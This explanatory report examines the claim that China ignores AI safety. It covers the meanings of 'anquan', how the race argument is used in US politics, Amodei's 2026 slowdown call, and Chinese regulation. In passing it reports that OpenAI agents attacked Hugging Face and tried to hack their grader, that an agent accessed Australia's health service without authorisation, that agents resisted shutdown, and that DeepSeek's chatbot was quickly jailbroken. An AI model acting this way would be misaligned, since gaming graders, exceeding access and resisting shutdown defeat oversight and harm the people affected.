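# Does China Ignore AI Safety? The Claim, Its Political Use and the Evidence

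## What the claim says and what "AI safety" means in it

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In Western debates about how far governments should enforce it, opponents of new rules, or of a pause in development, often point to China. Tse (2025), writing in Time magazine, summarised their reasoning as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" The wording is a critic's, since Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance, quoted the line to attack it. The host of *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, described discussions at a conference in Berkeley, some of them with technical staff at leading AI developers, in which people assumed that China "doesn't care about AI safety" or "will never slow down". In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Tse's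 colleague Kwan Yee Ng recalled that influential voices were already arguing in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, that China did not care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them.

This report distinguishes three versions of the claim. The broad claim is that China's government and AI companies both ignore AI safety. The narrower developer claim is that Chinese AI companies do less frontier-safety work than the leading Western ones. Frontier-safety work aims to prevent catastrophic harm, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control, from the most capable AI models. The no-reciprocity claim is a prediction that China would not slow its AI development if the West slowed first, which could be true even if China cares about safety.

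Each of these is a factual claim, and whether it is true does not depend on what Western governments should do about it. One can also be true while another is false. If Beijing policed AI strictly while Chinese companies skimped on tests for catastrophic risk, the developer claim would be true and the broad claim false. And a government could be worried about AI and still refuse to slow down because it did not trust its rival to do the same. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain if both held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that this dynamic between the two countries "is real".

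The race argument goes further and draws a conclusion about policy. It holds that the West should reject AI rules or a pause because China would take the lead. Thompson, a journalist, often hears it in four steps: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it can't slow down unless China does; China won't; therefore America can't. The third step is the no-reciprocity claim. The second has little to do with China and rests on a judgement about how much of its lead America would lose, how soon, and whether losing it would be worse than the danger in the first step. Someone could accept that Chinese companies are careless and still reject that judgement, because their carelessness doesn't make an American system that escapes control any less dangerous. The race argument also doesn't need any view of Chinese safety. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI,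 would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium in September 2026 on the grounds that "we will lose our edge to China", a reason that would apply equally if China were careful.

### Who "China" is in the claim

The claim treats many companies and several state bodies with different jobs as one actor. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers.

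Seven of those developers matter most here. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, when its success wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building artificial general intelligence, a machine smarter than human experts across fields, according to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and makes the Hy models. ByteDance developed TikTok. Moonshot, a start-up, makes Kimi, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes GLM. MiniMax makes M4, the highest-ranked Chinese model in early December 2026. Many of these companies' models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters.

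The leading American laboratories are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that these three filled the top ten places in a ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis on 8 December 2026. MiniMax-M4 was 18 points behind the leader, whereas the best Chinese model had been 4 points behind in January, though part of the difference comes from a change in how the ranking weights its tests. On offensive cyber tasks the gap is a matter of months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Moonshot model released in October matched an Anthropic model from June on three new tests. The size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured. As late as October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in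 the state newspaper China Daily, put the overall gap at around 3 percent.

The government body that AI companies deal with most is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), an essay from an American think tank, places the CAC on the side of "control", together with the Ministry of State Security, which runs foreign espionage and domestic political security. It places the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, on the side of "speed". These two carry out a programme that aims to bring the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. SCSP admits that this sorting is rough. The industry ministry helped to issue the rules on labelling AI-made content, and all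 four bodies answer to the same Party leadership. A smaller community of scientists and officials, including the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, is concerned with frontier risk, but SCSP judges that it has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

"China cares about AI safety" could be true of a laboratory in Shanghai but much less true of a planning official who has to meet a target for AI adoption.

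### Two kinds of safety and one Chinese word

In one example of frontier safety work, DeepSeek hired outside evaluators to test whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro system, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The test concerns what a capable system might do in the world, and it would make sense in any country.

Content safety is work to stop a model producing text or images that are illegal, politically forbidden or harmful to users. One example is a Chinese standard for generative AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which includes guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. The standard covers more than 30 risks, and several of them, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal data, would be familiar to regulators elsewhere. In the view of CSET's translators,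 a related draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, deals with some cybersecurity concerns but mainly aims to keep AI systems from generating what the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

The two kinds of work sometimes overlap, as when a filter blocks instructions for growing a pathogen. But success at one is usually weak evidence of success at the other. A model can give politically acceptable answers about Party history and also be very good at breaking into computer networks.

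In English, "safety" usually refers to things that might go wrong by themselves, as in aviation or engineering, and "security" to protection against an adversary. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) draws this distinction and notes that Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全). Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, explains that in Chinese policy the word can refer to extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models, or the control of politically sensitive content, and that some translators write "safety/security" instead of choosing one.

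The political sense of *anquan* is old and central. According to Hellström's *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of Party language, state *anquan* means consolidating the Communist Party's ruling position and protecting it from domestic and foreign threats. It covers political security, social stability and culture as well as military defence. In September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. According to SCSP, Chen began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare" and that a convincing fake of a senior leader might set off unrest. *Anquan* covers these threats as well as runaway machines, which an American reader might expect an essay on AI safety to discuss first.

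Falling behind the United States in AI can also count as a failure of *anquan*. Sheehan cites a long-standing Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". State control can be seen as the safeguard against rogue AI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) imagines Beijing's response to a system that humans cannot stop: cut the power, shut down the internet and detain whoever is responsible. That might not work against a system that had already copied itself abroad.

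Readers can therefore see agreement where there may be none. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, published in Chinese and English. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, treats the pledge as a case of "imagined convergence", in which Western readers assume that the Chinese term means what they mean by "safety". It applies the same warning to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

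Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake of assuming that Chinese officials always mean censorship when they say *anquan*. Context often makes the meaning clear. In July 2024, the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. It listed this alongside disaster relief, drug safety and biosecurity, and briefly addressed AI-generated content in a different section. Sheehan concludes that the phrase there refers to large-scale threats to public safety, though which ones remained unclear.

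Two people can therefore disagree about "AI safety in China" and both be right. Staff of the China Media Project took five minutes to jailbreak the chatbot on DeepSeek's website (get it past its own safeguards). They compared this with a British finding that jailbreaking some models takes up to seven hours. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different tests, but it led them to ask why a country "so fixated on AI regulation" lagged on something so basic. Much of the regulation was probably aimed at something else. Someone who says that China polices AI safety more strictly than the United States may mean the content rules, while someone who says that Chinese models are unsafe may mean that they are easy to jailbreak.

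### What would count as evidence

Taken literally, the broad claim says that the state and the companies both ignore safety, so one serious effort by either would refute it. But people who make the claim usually mean frontier safety, and a rule about political content is not evidence against that. The best evidence on the government's half of the claim is the law, specifically which duties bind companies, who enforces them and what harms they address. Speeches and policy papers are some evidence of what the leadership worries about, but they do not oblige a company to test anything. A rule's name is a poor guide to the harms it addresses. The CAC's first regulations on algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations", but Sheehan found that these were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social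 rights.

The developer claim is a comparison, so checking it requires the same information about companies in both countries. One source is what companies disclose, especially in system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. In 2024 Sheehan noted that universities produced much of China's technical research on frontier safety and that the leading Chinese companies published relatively little, unlike their American counterparts. That supports the developer claim as of 2024, but companies may test without publishing, which weakens this evidence. DeepSeek reportedly runs internal evaluations for frontier risks and does not publish the results, according to SCSP. A real shortfall could also have causes other than indifference. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves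 as fast followers that can rely on American laboratories' work on security and alignment (making a model pursue the aims its makers intend).

Outsiders can test a model even when its developer says nothing about safety, and open-weight models are easy to test. But once a developer has released the weights, as AISI points out, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model. Good behaviour in a test is then a weaker guide to how the model will behave when others use it, and the decision to release the weights becomes part of the company's safety record.

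The no-reciprocity claim is the hardest to check, because the West has not slowed down and China has had nothing to reciprocate. The available evidence is China's diplomatic conduct, including what it proposes, what it signs and how it answers proposals from others. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed as "fearmongering" a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a coordinated approach to slowing frontier AI. This counts in favour of the claim, but a government may treat an offer from another government differently. Later that month the American and Chinese presidents met in Washington and agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down. Donald Trump had written before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, so Xi Jinping had no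 American offer of a slowdown to accept or reject.

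## The argument that Chinese neglect rules out Western restraint

Thompson's four-step version leaves open how careful Chinese developers would be. If they would be careless, the argument gets stronger, because Western restraint then looks dangerous as well as futile:

1. Chinese developers are close enough behind Western ones to overtake them if the West slows down.
2. Chinese developers, or the government over them, would handle the most powerful systems less carefully.
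3. Western rules or a Western pause would slow only the West.
4. Restraint would therefore pass the lead to the less careful side and make the world less safe.

Prominent people have defended each premise, though seldom all of them at once. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper urging America not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier partly because they smuggle chips and use American computing power through data centres abroad, and that their own hardware is far behind. The paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total computing capacity in 2026 at only 4% of that of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and at 2% in 2027.

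David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", argued against one-sided restraint in early 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model. He defended Donald Trump's decision to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI by saying that the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

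Fewer people openly defend the premise that China is careless about AI safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Bauschard (2026) quotes this sentence in *The Race to What?* to dispute it. Amodei's essay contains the fullest statement of the case against restraint, although it argues for slowing down.

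Amodei added that Chinese projects which avoided those risks could still "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. This danger differs from an accident in which China loses control of its own system, because using AI to dominate others requires keeping it under control. If Chinese developers are careful, an accident is less likely, but domination is, if anything, easier. Someone who fears both can therefore accept that China takes safety seriously and still oppose giving up the lead.

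Many opponents of regulation argue only that rules would make American companies lose sales or the American military lose an advantage. This simpler argument would hold even if China were careful about AI safety. Of the people quoted in this section, only Amodei plainly bases his argument on Chinese carelessness, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent once came close.

### From China's 2017 plan to the fight over state laws

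American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. According to Transformer, technology companies soon used this fear to argue against regulation at home. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before the Senate in 2018 after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

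The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, collected similar remarks about antitrust law. A journalist photographed Zuckerberg's notes for a hearing, which included "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people also worried about the power of Chinese companies, which "are not going to be broken up". In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that a proposed federal privacy law could make American companies less competitive in a "global race with China".

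These are all arguments about market share, made on the assumption that Beijing would leave its own companies alone. AI Now objects that Beijing was doing the opposite, toughening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and developing data-protection law. Some scholars read the antitrust campaign as a way for the state to reassert control over private companies, but even on that reading the companies were restrained. The episode is a reason to check claims about what China will not do, though it concerned monopoly and privacy and has no direct bearing on frontier safety.

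Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used the argument against AI safety rules in a 2023 essay, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". He ranked a Chinese victory above every danger in the technology itself, so a perfectly safe Chinese system would alarm him as much as a careless one, and perhaps more.

A year later his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against California's SB 1047, which would have required AI companies to test their powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer describes the bill as the first American proposal to do so. The firm paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The strength of the website's warning depends on how much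 required testing would have slowed Californian companies. Such testing is a much smaller restraint than a pause, and an argument that works against a pause may fail against a test that takes a few weeks.

The rhetoric hardened in 2025. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". That summer the administration's AI Action Plan described the United States as racing for "global dominance" and proposed removing regulatory barriers and discouraging states from passing their own AI laws. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race. Its chief executive argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead.

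OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and, as Transformer notes, invoked it in every policy proposal. The company cited China to support faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright restrictions on training data. It contrasted American AI "built on democratic principles" with "autocratic, authoritarian AI" built by the Chinese Communist Party. This contrast is about whose values AI would serve, which goes beyond market share, but not about whether Chinese engineers are more likely to lose control of what they build.

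The administration has not applied the race argument in every case. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in the same month the White House banned two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law because America had no AI-specific safety law. Officials who believed that any delay would hand China the lead would have struggled to justify the ban.

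### The answers to the September 2026 slowdown call

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed its call for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. Replies from Washington followed within days, and nearly all mentioned China.

*Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the House Speaker warned on CNN on 13 September that "China will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI development. *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a repost of a Fox News report, quotes him more fully. He rejected "some sort of emergency moratorium" and proposed that company leaders meet Congress to find "the right balance". Amodei hadn't asked for a moratorium. His essay states that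 pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Two days later Johnson told reporters that the companies "can self-regulate" and that losing the edge to China would have "serious national security implications", according to Reuters. His argument was about military advantage, and he did not assume that Chinese promises are worthless. Before the meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, he said he was sure the two would need to "make commitments to one another", although he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI.

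Trump was blunter, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." During a trip to Ireland, he told reporters that America was leading China and that "frankly I want to keep it that way". CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) also reports that he insisted on keeping the lead. None of these remarks concerns how carefully China develops AI. Trump also denied the danger on which the argument from Chinese neglect depends. In a telephone call that Nvidia's Jensen Huang took during a conference talk, he called the alarm a "hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world. If he is right, a careless Chinese laboratory can't cause a takeover either, and the argument from neglect loses its force, leaving only the simpler argument about who wins.

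Bessent conceded more to the other side. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report of his view that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that America had to stay ahead of China. He wanted both and did not claim that one rules out the other. Earlier in 2026 he had given safety as the reason for wanting America ahead. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation, Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". That statement applies to Britain and France as much as to China, and Bessent gave no reason there to think that a standard written elsewhere would be worse.

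Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, attacked the slowdown without mentioning China in the posts that Garekar quotes. He accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. If the unreleased models were frightening enough, he wrote, the companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He did not address Amodei's point that a single company can't solve the problem because its competitors keep going when it stops. The omission is odd because Sacks had criticised the Biden order for restraining only one side.

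Outside government, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and said that Trump's instincts on technology are quite often correct.

### The same premise in the case for a slowdown

Amodei accepts that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and cites Bessent in support. He also thinks American companies are moving too fast, and gives two reasons in the essay. The first is that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer of 2026. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to, and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

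Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. The United States and other democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the argument that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes. If the slowdown lasted longer than that, the argument goes, Chinese projects that had not slowed "will pull ahead". If the lead were six months, American companies could together give up at most six months.

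Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, and believes that spending it on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But if America's overall lead over China is close to the roughly four months found on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, then on Amodei's own terms America can't slow down for a year unless it extends its lead or China slows down too.

Chip controls are meant to extend the lead. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), Amodei's essay urges the US government to keep China from buying powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against chip smugglers and against Chinese companies that use foreign data centres remotely. Amodei also wants action against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. He opposed selling advanced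 chips to China well before he called for a slowdown. In January 2026, as Trump was easing a ban on chip exports, he said that such sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). China's commerce ministry took the September essay as further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony".

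Other people who fear a Chinese lead support different policies, so that fear alone doesn't determine whether a government should regulate its own companies. The Biden administration, which according to Transformer saw almost every AI decision as part of a contest with China, restricted chip exports in October 2022 and issued the oversight order that Trump revoked. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee who chairs a group called Humans First, told Fox News that she wanted guardrails for children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race".

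Shultz complains that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. In a later interview with CBS News, Amodei granted that the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, since "even the Chinese don't want that". His claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment failures is also weak. The incident that helped persuade him to call for a slowdown happened at OpenAI, and he acknowledges in his essay that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese developers might still be worse, but showing that would require separate evidence about them.

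Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, objects instead that "lead" is too vague to support so much. A country could be ahead on model benchmarks and behind in robotics, energy or manufacturing, and drones also need factories, minerals and trained crews. He also says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control when he writes about America, but treating it as an obedient tool of the state when he writes about China. Amodei can partly answer this, because his sentence about China covers both a project that runs alignment risks and one that avoids them. He has less of an answer to Bauschard's point that an overwhelming American lead might provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. If Beijing thought that American companies were about to build a decisive system, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while it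 still could. An assessment of safety that includes the danger of losing the race should also include the danger of provoking a conflict.

Amodei (2026) maintained both parts of the position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November. He called for legislation limiting how fast AI can improve itself, and for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That reason concerns who would hold power, so it would apply even if Chinese laboratories were very cautious.

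### Who pays for the argument, and whether that matters

Critics say the race story benefits the companies that tell it. AI Now reports that in 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper arguing that a set of antitrust bills threatened national security. Former senior defence officials followed with a similarly worded letter. Politico later found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

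Transformer's investigation, which draws on a forthcoming academic paper, extends this history to AI. Besides the campaign against SB 1047 and Meta's funding of the American Edge Project, it describes Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched in August 2025. The fund raised more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Military suppliers had their own reasons to stress the threat. Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

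The payments help explain why policymakers hear the argument so often, but they are poor evidence that it is false. Andreessen Horowitz's money doesn't change how long a safety test takes or how far behind Moonshot is, and anyone can examine both questions without trusting the firm. Transformer acknowledges that some people who make the race argument are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Bauschard criticizes Amodei but agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues.

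A speaker's motive matters more when a claim rests on their word. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. An official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The officials couldn't check the claim by reasoning about it, so Altman's stake in the answer was a good reason to ask for proof. There is the same reason to ask for proof when American competitors confidently state that Chinese developers ignore safety.

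The same suspicion applies to advocates of restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the commercial race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Chip controls would also hold back competitors whose open-weight models undercut Anthropic's. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that focuses on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic.

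Transformer's more damaging objection is factual. It finds little sign that the Chinese state has entered a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt would need. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This evidence weakens the claim that China is running a Manhattan Project for AGI. It does less to weaken the premise that Chinese developers are close behind, because Moonshot can match an American model on cyber tasks whether or not Beijing has a plan for superintelligence.

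## The replies that China regulates more, or regulates something else

Two replies to the race argument dispute its picture of China. One is that China takes AI safety seriously and already regulates AI more than the United States does. The other is that China regulates AI heavily but mainly for political control, so strict rules can coexist with weak frontier safety. Both contradict the broad claim, but only the first could reassure an American who fears that a Chinese laboratory will lose control of a powerful system.

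### China as the stricter regulator

Tse (2025), in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, calls the claim that China neglects AI safety wrong and dangerous. He quotes Ding Xuexiang, whom he describes as China's top technology official, telling the Davos conference in January 2025 that unless the brakes work, "you can't step on the accelerator with confidence". Tse concludes that Chinese leaders see safety as a condition of developing AI quickly, whereas the race argument treats it as a hindrance.

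Most of Tse's evidence concerns the state. In April 2025 Xi Jinping warned a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, about "unprecedented" risks from AI. The national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators require safety assessments before companies launch generative AI, and when Tse wrote they had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant products from the market. In the first half of 2025 China issued more national AI standards than in the previous three years combined. Tse also reports that the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier safety more than doubled in a year.

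The removals are good evidence that officials enforce their rules, but not that they address frontier safety. A product can break Chinese rules by mishandling a political question or skipping a registration, and the total doesn't separate such cases from dangerous ones. The papers concern frontier safety, but universities wrote much of that research in 2024, so an increase in papers doesn't necessarily mean that companies changed their practices.

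Tse also has a stake. His organisation, Concordia AI, works with Chinese developers and helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory write its framework for frontier risks, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It would gain little by calling its partners careless. But most of the items on his list are public acts of the Chinese state, so they can be checked independently.

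Madeline Carr, a scholar of cybersecurity and global politics, made a similar case after Amodei called for a slowdown. In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, Carr (2026) found a "China-shaped hole" in his plan, which treats China as the difficult last participant in a system that America and its allies must build first. She says China has been building such a system since 2022, starting with recommendation algorithms and then moving to synthetic media and public chatbots. She argues that China already has evaluation, filing with regulators, technical standards and government oversight, which are still aspirations in America.

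Carr concedes that Chinese security assessments are "not identical" to the evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies, but says they "perform some of the same functions". The difference may matter more than she allows. The 2023 measures she describes apply to AI services offered to the public. Amodei is worried about models that a company uses internally to build the next one, and an assessment tied to a public launch could miss those.

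For catastrophic risks, Carr relies on a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026, which covers chemical, biological and nuclear misuse and the loss of human control. She quotes an October 2025 Carnegie Endowment analysis, which describes an earlier version of the framework as an attempt to advance frontier safety "without the need for heavy handed regulatory interventions". If that description also fits version 3.0, it weakens her argument, because the Chinese document closest to Amodei's concerns would be designed to spare companies heavy regulation.

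Carr also directs the charge of carelessness at the United States. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's state healthcare service, and she objects to a market-led model that means "privatising the rewards of AI while exporting its risks". The Australian government might therefore see the United States as the careless AI power.

Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, gives a more guarded version of this reply. In *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, a Financial Times column that Al Bayan carried in Arabic, Sacks (2026) says she often hears Western commentators claim that American researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Party. She says people use this claim as a pretext for blocking new safeguards in the United States. She grants that censorship is central to Chinese regulation and that officials review models mainly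 to check that they follow the content rules.

But she also finds Chinese rules that go further than Western ones, and her best evidence is how companies reacted to them. When she visited China in the summer of 2026, many technology firms told her they were worried about complying with a new regulation on companion chatbots, which is meant to prevent self-harm and suicide. Some had withdrawn their AI agents from app stores, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected nobody to enforce the rule. The harm is not political, so the example fits badly with the view that Beijing cares only about the Party. But the harm is not catastrophic either, so the example is little evidence about frontier safety.

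Sacks adds that Chinese rules often follow incidents at home, because the Party must seem responsive to keep its authority. When Baidu's driverless taxis appeared in Wuhan, for example, protests by taxi drivers drew the leadership's attention. This approach suits harms that appear early and on a small scale, but it would work badly for a disaster that came without warning. It could work for some frontier risks, and Sacks says that the new safety framework was a response to recent incidents that included AI agents resisting attempts to shut them down.

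### Strict rules in the service of control

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) thinks Americans misread China because they project their own debate onto it. The American debate is about safety and speed, or how fast AI should advance relative to people's ability to evaluate and secure it. Lee says the main Chinese debate is about control and speed. "Control" means the Party's command over information, data and social order, and "speed" covers both how quickly the economy adopts AI and how quickly companies improve their models.

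A government with these priorities can regulate strictly without wanting to slow down. Lee's main evidence is the September 2026 essay by the Minister of State Security, who responded to the dangers of AI by calling for stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more home-grown technology. Lee writes that the minister sees security as "the political condition that allows development and adoption to continue". This idea is close to the remark about brakes and accelerators that Tse quotes, but Tse reads it as a commitment to safety, while Lee reads it as a commitment to keeping the Party in charge as the country speeds up AI development.

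The same reading explains how Donald Trump and Beijing could both reject a slowdown in September 2026 and then agree to talks on managing AI risk. Rejecting a slowdown conflicts with agreeing to talks only if the risks Beijing wants to manage are the ones for which Amodei wants to slow down. Lee asked "whose control?" when Xi said during his visit to Washington that AI must stay under human control.

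Lee accepts that Chinese companies do real safety work but thinks that regulation pulls their attention elsewhere. A politically unacceptable chatbot answer can put a developer's business at risk now, whereas a catastrophic failure is distant and uncertain. On this account, strict content rules might even crowd out frontier safety work. This is plausible, but Lee doesn't show how companies divide their staff or money between content compliance and frontier safety. American companies also face pressure, mostly commercial, to favour the near term.

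SCSP exists to promote American competitiveness. Transformer lists it and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race with China to build artificial general intelligence. These are reasons for caution about Lee's emphasis. But Lee doesn't call China indifferent to frontier risk, and the argument rests largely on Chinese official documents that others can check.

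The desire for control might itself lead to frontier safety. Thorbecke calls Beijing "notoriously obsessed with control" and counts this as a reason to take its safety efforts seriously. She writes that officials have little incentive to let autonomous machines run wild if that would threaten the Party's grip. This incentive depends largely on whether officials believe machines could escape their control. An official who expects to cut the power in time has no strong reason to demand difficult tests beforehand, however much he values control.

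Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, starts from the behaviour of Chinese models in his reply to an opinion article in Nature. The article said that China leads the world in AI governance and urged other governments to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. After DeepSeek's chatbot was easily jailbroken, Colville asked why China trailed a country with "little to no AI regulation".

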